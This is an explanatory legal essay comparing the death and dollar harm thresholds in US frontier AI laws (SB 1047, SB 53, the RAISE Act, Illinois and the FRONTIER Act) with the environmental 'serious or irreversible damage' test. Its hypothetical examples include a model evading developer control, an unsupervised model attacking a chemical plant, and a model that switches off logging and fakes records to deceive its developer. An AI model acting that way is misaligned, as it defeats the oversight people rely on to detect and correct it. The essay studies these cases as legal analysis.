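# Harm Thresholds in AI Statutes and the "Serious or Irreversible Damage" Test

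## What harm thresholds do and where these ones come from

A harm threshold is the amount or kind of harm that someone must cause or risk before a legal duty applies. For example, a law might require drivers to report a collision that injures someone, but not one that only scratches a bumper. The first American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose models, also contain harm thresholds. In California and New York, the main ones are now death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Environmental lawmakers have often set thresholds without figures. Since the early 1990s, their standard phrase has been "serious or irreversible damage", which on its face covers losses that nobody can undo as well as large ones.

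Besides the harm threshold, which determines the dangers a company's duties cover, the AI laws contain numbers that determine which companies have those duties. Under SB 53, the California law, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

### What a threshold selects

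The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, never became law, but it best shows the range of uses for a harm threshold. It defined "critical harm" once (broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage) and based three duties on that definition. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. The developer would also have had to tell the state's Attorney General within 72 hours about any safety incident, meaning an event of a listed kind that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

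A badly placed threshold does different damage in each of these roles. If the threshold for assessment is too high, companies never study some of the risks they create. If the threshold for reporting is too high, officials don't hear about events they might have acted on. If the threshold for a ban is too low, useful models stay off the market. So there is no obvious reason to use one number for every role, and SB 1047 did not rely entirely on one. The Attorney General could have sought the bill's heaviest fines, which for a first violation were up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, when a violation caused death or bodily harm to even one other person.

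SB 53 uses a different term, "catastrophic risk", and attaches milder duties to it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarize its assessments when it releases a new model. The framework must also describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined the harm but left each company to decide which test results should count as a warning of it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the law passed, says that the bill prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

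The same term also affects employees. SB 53 protects a worker responsible for safety from retaliation for going to the authorities if the worker reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A worker worried about a smaller or more unusual harm needs another ground for protection, such as a breach of the law's disclosure rules.

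### Risk beforehand, harm afterwards

A legislature can apply a harm threshold to a risk, before anyone is hurt, or to an event that has already happened. A threshold of 50 deaths means something different in each case.

Before any harm occurs, somebody has to judge how bad it would be and how likely it is. The AI statutes give a number for severity but only an adjective for likelihood. In SB 1047 the risk had to be "unreasonable"; in SB 53 it must be "foreseeable and material". Suppose a developer's own experts estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills thousands. The deaths are far above the threshold, but the definition gives no figure for how likely a material risk must be, so careful people could disagree about whether this one qualifies.

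Once harm has occurred, whoever applies the threshold no longer has to estimate its probability. They have to count the deaths, assess the damage and establish that the model materially contributed, which may be hard but is at least a question of fact. The finding is more certain than a forecast, but it comes too late to prevent that harm. If the damage is repairable, a prompt report can start the repair. If it isn't, a report can only help limit the spread or prevent the next case.

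SB 53 has a separate term for events, "critical safety incident". A developer must report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only one of the four kinds of incident is a catastrophic risk that came true. Two others require just a single death or bodily injury, caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of the model. The last requires no injury, and covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials are to judge this last kind by the future risk it reveals, so the line between before and after harm is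 not perfectly clear.

Earlier drafters relied much more on this mixed kind of threshold. Under SB 1047, theft of model weights was reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Under SB 53, the same theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The committee's analysis lists the change among several made to meet opponents' concerns, and describes it as narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The difference would matter little for most property crimes, since the police can recover a stolen car, but a thief can copy model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. By the time an injury makes the theft reportable, it may be too late to recover the weights.

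### How the AI texts came about

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate followed a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. That same month, New York's legislators approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators pass amendments already agreed with her (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). She signed the amendments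 on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The last step came close to replacing the act. Hochul had opened the negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported, and legislators then bargained some stricter provisions back in. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version passed in June, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate (2026) text repealed that article and put SB 53's "catastrophic risk" in its place. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, confirms that the two states now use the same definition. The figures match because New York adopted California's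 wording, not because two legislatures separately concluded that 50 people and $1 billion mark the right line.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Ban on release where the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
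| Theft of model weights, nobody hurt | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk | Not reportable | Not reportable |

With the ban gone, the threshold now governs what companies study and disclose. Neither law forbids releasing a model because of the harm it might do, though a developer must follow its own published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while the New York bill was still on Hochul's desk, singled out the "unreasonable risk" standard as a difference between the two states, but that difference no longer exists.

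### The formula from Rio

The environmental phrase became famous through Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for proof before they act against a grave threat.

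Many other drafters have used the same or similar words. Chris Tollefson, in a chapter of Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*, counts close to one hundred international agreements and scores of national environmental and public health laws that contain the precautionary principle, though not always in the Rio wording. Article 3 of the United Nations climate convention repeats the threat clause word for word, and Canada's Species at Risk Act includes the phrase "serious or irreversible damage to the listed wildlife species". Australia's governments adopted nearly the same sentence as Rio's in their own environmental agreement, also from 1992, but omitted the condition that measures be cost-effective. NASCO (1997), the body that manages North Atlantic salmon, quotes the Australian version in a paper on its own use of precaution.

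Tollefson borrows a scheme from the philosopher Per Sandin that makes these rules easier to compare with the AI statutes. Sandin divides any precautionary rule into four parts: the threat, the uncertainty about it, the action that follows, and the command, which makes the action compulsory or optional. The harm threshold is the first part, and in Principle 15 it is serious or irreversible damage. A rival statement of the principle, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, has almost no threshold because it covers any threat to the environment or human health. It is usually regarded as the stronger version, largely for that reason.

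SB 53 fits the same scheme, with catastrophic risk as the threat and assessment and disclosure as the action. It departs most from Rio in how it treats uncertainty. Under Principle 15, scientific doubt does not excuse delay, but SB 53's main duties apply only to risks that are foreseeable and material, so a danger that experts can describe only vaguely may fall outside the law. This contrast has limits. A foreseeable risk is still uncertain, and SB 53 requires companies to study and publish, which costs less than the measures an environmental regulator might impose. Principle 15 only removes an excuse for not taking action that is worth its cost. It does not by itself create a duty to assess or report anything.

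Read literally, the "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" means that irreversible damage meets the test even if it isn't serious, although courts have had to decide how literally to take it. The definitions in the AI statutes have no equivalent test based on irreversibility alone.

### Severe, irreversible and non-compensable

Severity is the size of a harm. If a warehouse burns down with its stock, the loss may run to tens of millions of dollars, which most people would consider severe. But the owner can replace the building and stock and be trading again within a year or two.

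A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take a very long time or be prohibitively expensive. Losing the only print of a family photograph is irreversible, but it is a minor harm, at least to people outside the family, and no sensible legislature would create a regulator to prevent such losses.

The remaining property, non-compensability, is easier to overlook. A harm is non-compensable if money cannot make the victim whole. If a thief takes a widow's wedding ring, no payment would make up for it, but the harm is reversible as long as the ring exists, because the police may find it and return it. A harm can also be irreversible but compensable. When a power cut closes a shop for a day, nobody can return the day, but a payment equal to the lost profit leaves the shopkeeper no worse off. Irreversibility and non-compensability are therefore separate properties, though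 they often occur together, as in a death.

Whether a harm counts as reversible can depend on what is counted as lost. The burnt warehouse counts as reversible because another building would do the same job. If it had also held a town's only set of old parish records, the building would still be replaceable but the records would not, and the insurer's estimate might barely change. A dollar threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a loss can be reversed, because it measures only the price of what burned.

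Deaths complicate the contrast, since every death is permanent and the AI laws do count deaths. But the laws treat them as a quantity, so the definition of catastrophic risk covers a risk of 51 deaths but not 50. Should a law on frontier AI impose duties because a harm is irreversible, even when the deaths and dollar losses fall below its thresholds? If so, what wording would let a developer or regulator recognize such harm in time to act?

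## How to tell whether an AI event meets the death or dollar threshold

Suppose a company leaves a frontier model running unsupervised overnight. The model breaks into a chemical plant's control system and opens the wrong valves, causing an explosion that kills 30 people, seriously injures another 25 and destroys $700 million worth of equipment. This harm is large enough under California's SB 53 because deaths and serious injuries count together, and 55 is more than 50. The definition also depends on how the harm happened, so if an engineer had checked and approved each of the model's steps, the same explosion would probably fall outside it.

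The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has six parts, and all of them must hold:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm reaches one of two sizes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion.
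4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model does one of three listed things.
6. No exclusion applies.

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains all six parts too, so the analysis below also applies there. It is easiest to start with the model's conduct, although it isn't the first part, because it rules out the most events.

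### What the model has to do

A frontier model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

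The model at the chemical plant carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, so the attack qualifies. The case is harder if a hacker steers a model through the same attack and checks every step. The hacker is supervising the model, and the definition doesn't limit "human" to people with good intentions. Read literally, the definition excludes that attack unless the model also evaded someone's control. The rule for weapons is different because the model only has to help a human.

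For the listed crimes, whoever applies the test has to imagine a human in the model's place. This is simple for the outward act, but murder and theft also depend on intent, and SB 53 has no rule on whether to assume it. An early draft of SB 1047 did. According to a June 2024 analysis for the California Legislature, that draft covered conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if undertaken by a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 omits those words, so a developer could argue that a killing by a model without anything like intent does not count as murder under the test.

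Many possible disasters fit nothing on the list. The definition does not cover ordinary malfunctions, for example, no matter how many people they kill. Suppose hospitals use a model to calculate drug doses, doctors sign off on its figures, and an error kills 500 patients. That is about ten times the threshold, but the event falls outside the definition because the model did not help with a weapon, commit an unsupervised crime or evade anyone's control.

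### Counting people and dollars

The count includes everyone the incident kills or seriously injures, but SB 53 does not define "serious injury". If a leak kills 10 people and sends 60 to hospital, whether it meets the threshold depends on how many of the 60 count as seriously injured.

Summaries of the rule tend to lose these details. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the September analysis of SB 53, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out the injured. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarizes a federal bill with the same numbers, gives the figure as "50+", but exactly 50 would not be enough under the bill itself.

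The dollar threshold covers only property, whether tangible or intangible. Wrecked machinery counts, and stolen money should too, but it is doubtful that lost income does. If a cyberattack closes a port for two weeks, shippers may lose $2 billion in business even though nothing they own was broken or stolen. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 used a looser phrase, damage to "rights in money or property", which would have given those shippers a better argument that their losses counted.

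Falls in share prices do not count. If the chemical plant's owner is a listed company and its shares lose $3 billion in value the next morning, the property damage is still $700 million. This is sensible for a law about physical and financial destruction, since share prices fall for many reasons and often recover. It also prevents a fall in the developer's own share price from counting as a catastrophe under the law.

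Harm to people and dollar losses cannot be combined to meet the definition. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property does not qualify, because it falls short of both thresholds.

### One incident, or many

SB 53 doesn't define "incident" either. The explosion is plainly a single incident. But an unsupervised model might spend six months stealing $60,000 from each of 20,000 people's pension accounts, for a total of $1.2 billion. Those thefts would meet the dollar threshold only if they counted as a single incident, as a prosecutor would argue, rather than 20,000 separate ones, as the developer would.

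*CalCompute* (2025), a July analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill then covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have covered the theft from pension accounts, which is obviously a scheme. By September the bill no longer included "scheme, or course of conduct", and a court could take the deletion as a sign that legislators did not want schemes to count. SB 1047 was also broader than the September wording, at least for cyberattacks, because it counted a "series" of attacks. The RAISE Act as passed had no single-incident rule.

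The single-incident requirement affects more than fraud. It will tend to exclude irreversible losses that build up gradually, as when a river loses its fish a few at a time, even if the total loss is enormous.

### Foresight and contribution

The definition requires that the risk be material, meaning roughly that it is too substantial to ignore, and that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer need not be the main cause or the one running the model. Because the definition covers storage as well as use and deployment, a company that guards its model weights badly can contribute to harm a thief later causes with them.

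The RAISE Act as passed had a stricter rule for cases where another person inflicted the harm. The New York State Senate text attributed that harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Legislators dropped that test when they adopted California's wording.

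The requirement that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable" causes a problem even after the harm has happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore argue that a disaster nobody foresaw was never a catastrophic risk, even if it killed 200 people. This argument was not available under the RAISE Act as passed, because it defined critical harm by the harm itself and did not require that anyone could have foreseen it.

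### What the exclusions remove

Besides the rule on share prices, SB 53 excludes three sources of risk, including lawful activity of the federal government and harm caused by a model together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The software exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

The exclusion for public information matters more. It removes risks from information a model gives out if substantially similar information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model, including one too small to be a frontier model). A chatbot that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk under this law. The exclusion would not help the developer in the chemical plant example, because the model's actions caused the harm, not information someone learned from it.

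California's legislators reached this wording by narrowing a much broader exemption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 as it stood that March, shows that the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. According to the June analysis, this might leave out a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. So the committee limited the exemption to information. It admitted that the narrower exemption was still imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. SB 53 partly closes that gap by requiring a source other than a foundation model, although it may be hard to prove where a web page came from.

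### How the earlier definitions differ

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | Death or serious injury of more than 50 |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
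| Inflation adjustment | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Several incidents together | A series of cyberattacks counts | No single-incident rule | Single incident only |
| Catch-all clause | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |
| Main duties | Assess, safeguard, report; no release at unreasonable risk | Safeguard, report; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework, assess, disclose, report |

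SB 1047 is the hardest of these to apply. The California Legislature gave no number for "mass casualties", so a developer facing a ban on release would have had to guess whether 20 deaths were enough. Under the bill's clause on weapons, only casualties counted. A radiological bomb that killed three people and left a city center uninhabitable for decades would not have met that clause, whatever the cleanup cost.

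The catch-all clause might have covered that case, since it extended to "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the listed ones. An irreversible loss with few deaths had a better chance of qualifying under this clause than anywhere else in these texts. But the test was still severity, so a lawyer would have had to argue that the permanence of the contamination made it as grave as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the bill had no guidance on how to compare them. Vagueness is a serious fault in a clause that can keep a product off the market, so later drafters understandably left the clause out, but they put nothing in its place.

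Inflation matters less in the short run. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion loses half its value in a little over 23 years, so SB 53's dollar threshold will slowly become easier to meet while its casualty threshold stays the same. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar threshold for inflation.

### Where the numbers came from

In March 2024, SB 1047 counted mass casualties only if a weapon caused them. For cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, the test was $500 million in damage. By June, mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes counted too. The June amendments also made "critical harm" the bill's central term, because earlier versions had switched confusingly between harms and the "hazardous capabilities" that might lead to them.

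The first version of the RAISE Act to pass both houses, in June 2025, replaced "mass casualties" with a threshold of 100 people and doubled the dollar threshold to $1 billion. In July, SB 53 had almost the same thresholds, at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. By 5 September, SB 53's threshold for people had dropped from 100 to 50, while its dollar threshold was unchanged.

The July analysis justifies a high threshold by saying that it "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason to choose a large number, but it would support 50, 100 or 300 equally well. The September analysis repeats much of the same passage but omits that sentence, and its discussion of the definition does not explain the new figure.

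Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the bill, which is surprising because most of the September amendments that the committee lists narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Those amendments removed audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added exclusions. Supporters may have gained the lower number in return for losing the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" and the clause on models that assist in a cyberattack, but this is a guess.

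Lawmakers justified the list of conduct by pointing to what is new in AI, but they gave no comparable argument for the death and dollar thresholds. California's expert working group had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. According to the committee, each listed capability would once have required expert-level knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

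Lighter duties may also have made it easier to agree on a low number. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most pro-regulatory state experiments had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A company will fight over the exact number of people in the threshold if it must stop selling a model, but the difference between 50 and 100 probably matters little to it if it only has to publish an assessment of the danger.

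### What the numbers imply about the price of a life

Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives an implied rate of exchange:

- SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended: $1 billion / 50 = $20 million a person.
- The RAISE Act as passed, and SB 53 as of July 2025: $1 billion / 100 = $10 million a person.

Nobody can do the sum for SB 1047, because "mass casualties" has no number.

For comparison, federal agencies use an official figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what any particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That was the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024, and the department raises it most years to reflect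 prices and incomes.

The official value therefore falls between the two implied rates. At $13.7 million a life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths. Both 50 and 100 are reasonably close to that, so the death and dollar thresholds are at least roughly in proportion. They would be far out of proportion if the law had paired $1 billion with five deaths or 5,000.

SB 53 does not treat a person as worth $20 million. It counts a serious injury the same as a death, although no agency values them equally. Either figure is enough without the other, so nobody applying the law has to convert deaths into dollars. The incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, even though counting the deaths at the official rate would add about $617 million and bring the total to roughly $1.5 billion. The drafting history also suggests that the ratio meant nothing to the drafters,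 since it doubled between July and September and they did not mention it.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that both thresholds measure the size of the harm, in deaths or in dollars. Neither figure changes if the damage is permanent.

### Which incidents a developer must report

An event can be a critical safety incident under SB 53 without being catastrophic. All frontier developers must report these incidents, including developers too small to be required to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. The list of qualifying events changed considerably between July and September 2025, and the federal bill introduced the following year is closer to the July version.

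| Incident | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Always counts | Counts if it results in death or bodily injury | Always counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Always counts |
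| Deception of the developer to subvert controls, outside a test | Always counts | Counts if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Counts if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Counts | Counts | Counts |

For theft and loss of control, a single minor injury is enough to make an event reportable, but the result can be strange if nobody gets hurt. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of equipment in an empty warehouse district. Because nobody is killed or injured and the damage is below $1 billion, the company has nothing to report under SB 53 unless the model also deceived its developer. The July draft would have required the company to report the same event.

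The enacted rule on theft also has a practical weakness. A developer that discovers a break-in may know exactly which files the thieves copied, but whether the theft results in an injury depends on what they do with the files months later, probably in secret and possibly in another country. The developer may never hear of the injury, or may be unable to connect it to the stolen model. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, the test was whether the theft had raised the risk of critical harm, which the developer could try to assess when it discovered the break-in.

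Both earlier texts also covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, but SB 53 has no equivalent. If a model's safeguards fail and the developer notices in time, it can repair them without telling the state.

The whistleblower section of SB 53 has a broader version of the rule on theft. It counts stealing a model's weights as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death, bodily injury or any damage to property. But this definition mainly determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. It does not widen what the company has to report.

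Deception is reportable even if no one is hurt, but the model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. For example, a model doing routine work inside the company might switch off a logging system and fake records to hide the gap. This would qualify if the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The developer would make that judgment first, since the state could hardly know about the episode unless the developer reported it.

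The category for catastrophic risks that materialize is ambiguous because "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" can be read in two ways. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, but the wind changes and only 12 people die, the incident could count because the risk was of more than 50 deaths and some of that harm occurred. It could also fall outside the category because it never reached the threshold. A cautious developer would report it, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could rely on the second reading.

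### Illinois and Congress

Illinois has since adopted the same threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also repeats California's four kinds of incident, including the rule that the theft of model weights counts only once someone is dead or injured. Three states now use the figure of 50 people, but its adoption by more states since September 2025 does not make it better supported.

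The Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress, departed from the state model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and an event could be a critical safety incident without hurting anyone. However, its definition of a critical safety incident left out the deception of developers.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026, with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' death and dollar thresholds and their single-incident rule. But it extends the weapons clause to cyber weapons and covers any assistance in developing or releasing one that is not publicly available. The hacker who steers a model through an attack would therefore be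 more likely to fall under this definition than under California's.

The bill's list of incidents is also broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds require no harm at all. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads the clause on loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That reading may be too broad, since the bill does not define loss of control, but on its face the clause sets no minimum amount of damage. For stolen weights, the FRONTIER Act would restore the early warning that California's legislators gave up.

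The same bill uses the harm threshold in a new way, by having government-licensed independent organizations judge whether the largest developers have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and magnitude of each. A permanent loss would count the same as a repairable one of equal size and probability, unless an assessor treated permanence as part of magnitude, which the definition neither requires nor forbids.

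The harm definitions in SB 1047, SB 53, either version of the RAISE Act, the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act as introduced do not include irreversibility. The FRONTIER Act's definitions come closest with the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in a model's deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The examples include releasing model weights, which a company cannot take back once others have copied them, but also adding a new feature, which the company can switch off.

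Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that defines dangers by kind rather than by a count. They include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and serious erosion of civil liberties. Such a definition could cover an irreversible loss of control before there were 51 victims, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides what is serious.

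Other proposals would attach stronger powers to whatever definition they use. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge applying such a rule would need to know whether "catastrophic" covers an irreversible danger that threatens few lives and little property. The definition that three states have enacted does not cover such a danger.

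## How courts decide whether environmental damage is "serious or irreversible"

Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council (2006) is now the usual starting point in Australia for deciding whether a threat is "serious or irreversible" and what follows if it is. The case began when the phone company Telstra proposed to improve poor mobile coverage in Cheltenham, a suburb in northwest Sydney, by putting two antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. Some residents feared that radiation from the antennas would harm their health, and the local council refused permission against the advice of its own officers. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales.

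*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) reports that the court accepted expert evidence that the radiation "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on objectors without expertise, who argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle even if the antennas met every safety standard. In this kind of appeal the court decides the application afresh, so Justice Brian Preston had to rule on that argument himself.

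The planning statute did not list the principle among the things to consider, but Preston held that the public interest, which was listed, was broad enough to include the principle.

### The two conditions

Under the judgment, the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. The judge, Preston, later explained and defended this reading in a lecture, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (2017).

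The damage need not have happened yet, but courts disagree about how likely it must be. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean likelihood or probability. The Supreme Court of Victoria held that even an extremely unlikely risk can count, provided it is not far-fetched or fanciful. On the Victorian reading, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster could well be a threat.

Preston listed eight factors for judging whether threatened damage is serious or irreversible. Only one has a clear counterpart in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

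| Factor in Telstra | Nearest part of SB 53's definition |
|---|---|
| Spatial scale, from local to international | None |
| Magnitude of possible impacts on natural and human systems | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Perceived value of the threatened environment | None, except where it is property with a price |
| Timing and persistence of the impacts | None |
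| Complexity and connectivity of the impacts | None |
| Manageability, given the means available and whether they are acceptable | None |
| Public concern, and how far evidence supports it | None |
| Reversibility, and the time, difficulty and expense of reversing the impacts | None |

The list has no weights or pass mark, so two judges could agree on all eight factors and still disagree about the result. It also leaves room for confusion about reversibility, which depends on whether anyone can undo the damage, not on whether the developer can undo the project. Telstra could have taken its antennas down in a day, but if the radiation had made people ill, removing the antennas might not have cured them.

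The residents' argument failed at the first condition because Preston found no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Public concern is one of the factors, but he gave the residents' fears little weight because they had no reasonable basis in evidence. Uncertainty alone was not enough, so he did not have to decide how much there was. He found no logical basis for refusing Telstra permission.

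### What happens when a threat passes

Preston read the second condition, a lack of full scientific certainty, as requiring considerable uncertainty. Scientists are never fully certain about anything, so if any doubt were enough, the condition would exclude nothing. If the science is fairly settled and the damage is coming, the law may still require measures, but he calls these preventative rather than precautionary.

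The uncertainty must also be scientific. A theory may meet this requirement if it is rigorous and at least a minority of the scientific community supports it, but a hunch does not. The more serious the damage a rule covers, the less certain a court needs to be that the threat is real.

If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the damage will occur unless the developer shows that the threat is absent or negligible. If a credible but disputed study had linked antennas like Telstra's to lasting illness, the company would have had to rebut it. Otherwise, when the court weighed the application, it would have assumed that the antennas would cause the illness.

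It could still have approved the antennas. The assumed damage is one consideration, and the law does not automatically rank it above social and economic ones. Any precaution must be proportionate to how grave and how uncertain the threat is, and its cost also matters. For the antennas, that might have meant lower power and regular radiation measurements rather than a ban.

Courts have sometimes told developers to gather more information first, or let them use adaptive management, which means proceeding in stages with monitoring. Adaptive management works badly if the damage is already permanent when monitoring detects it. New Zealand's Supreme Court has said that prohibition may be right where damage is likely to be irreversible, where a threat is imminent and measures to address it are urgent, or where species are particularly vulnerable.

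The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel has criticized the judgment for separating the threat from the uncertainty about it, as though both were measurable. She also objects that requiring scientific plausibility could exclude the unexpected harms the principle was meant to cover. Preston replies that the wording requires both conditions, and that the only precaution against an implausible threat would be a blanket ban on development. This is a good answer when the threat is pure speculation, but it is less convincing for a technology so new that nobody has studied the danger, since a missing study doesn't make the danger implausible.

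The burden shift has a different weakness. Schuijers (2023), in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change*, points out that a developer can hardly prove a risk negligible when the precautionary principle applies only because the science is unclear. Courts reviewing official decisions have tended not to require this proof. Schuijers prefers to say that the principle lowers the standard of proof for whoever alleges the threat.

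### What "or" does

Read literally, "serious or irreversible" means that damage of either kind should meet the first condition. An oil spill that a company can clean up in three years may be serious without being irreversible. The loss of a rare moss from its only known rock is irreversible, even though the moss may cover only a few square feet and its loss may not affect anyone's health or income.

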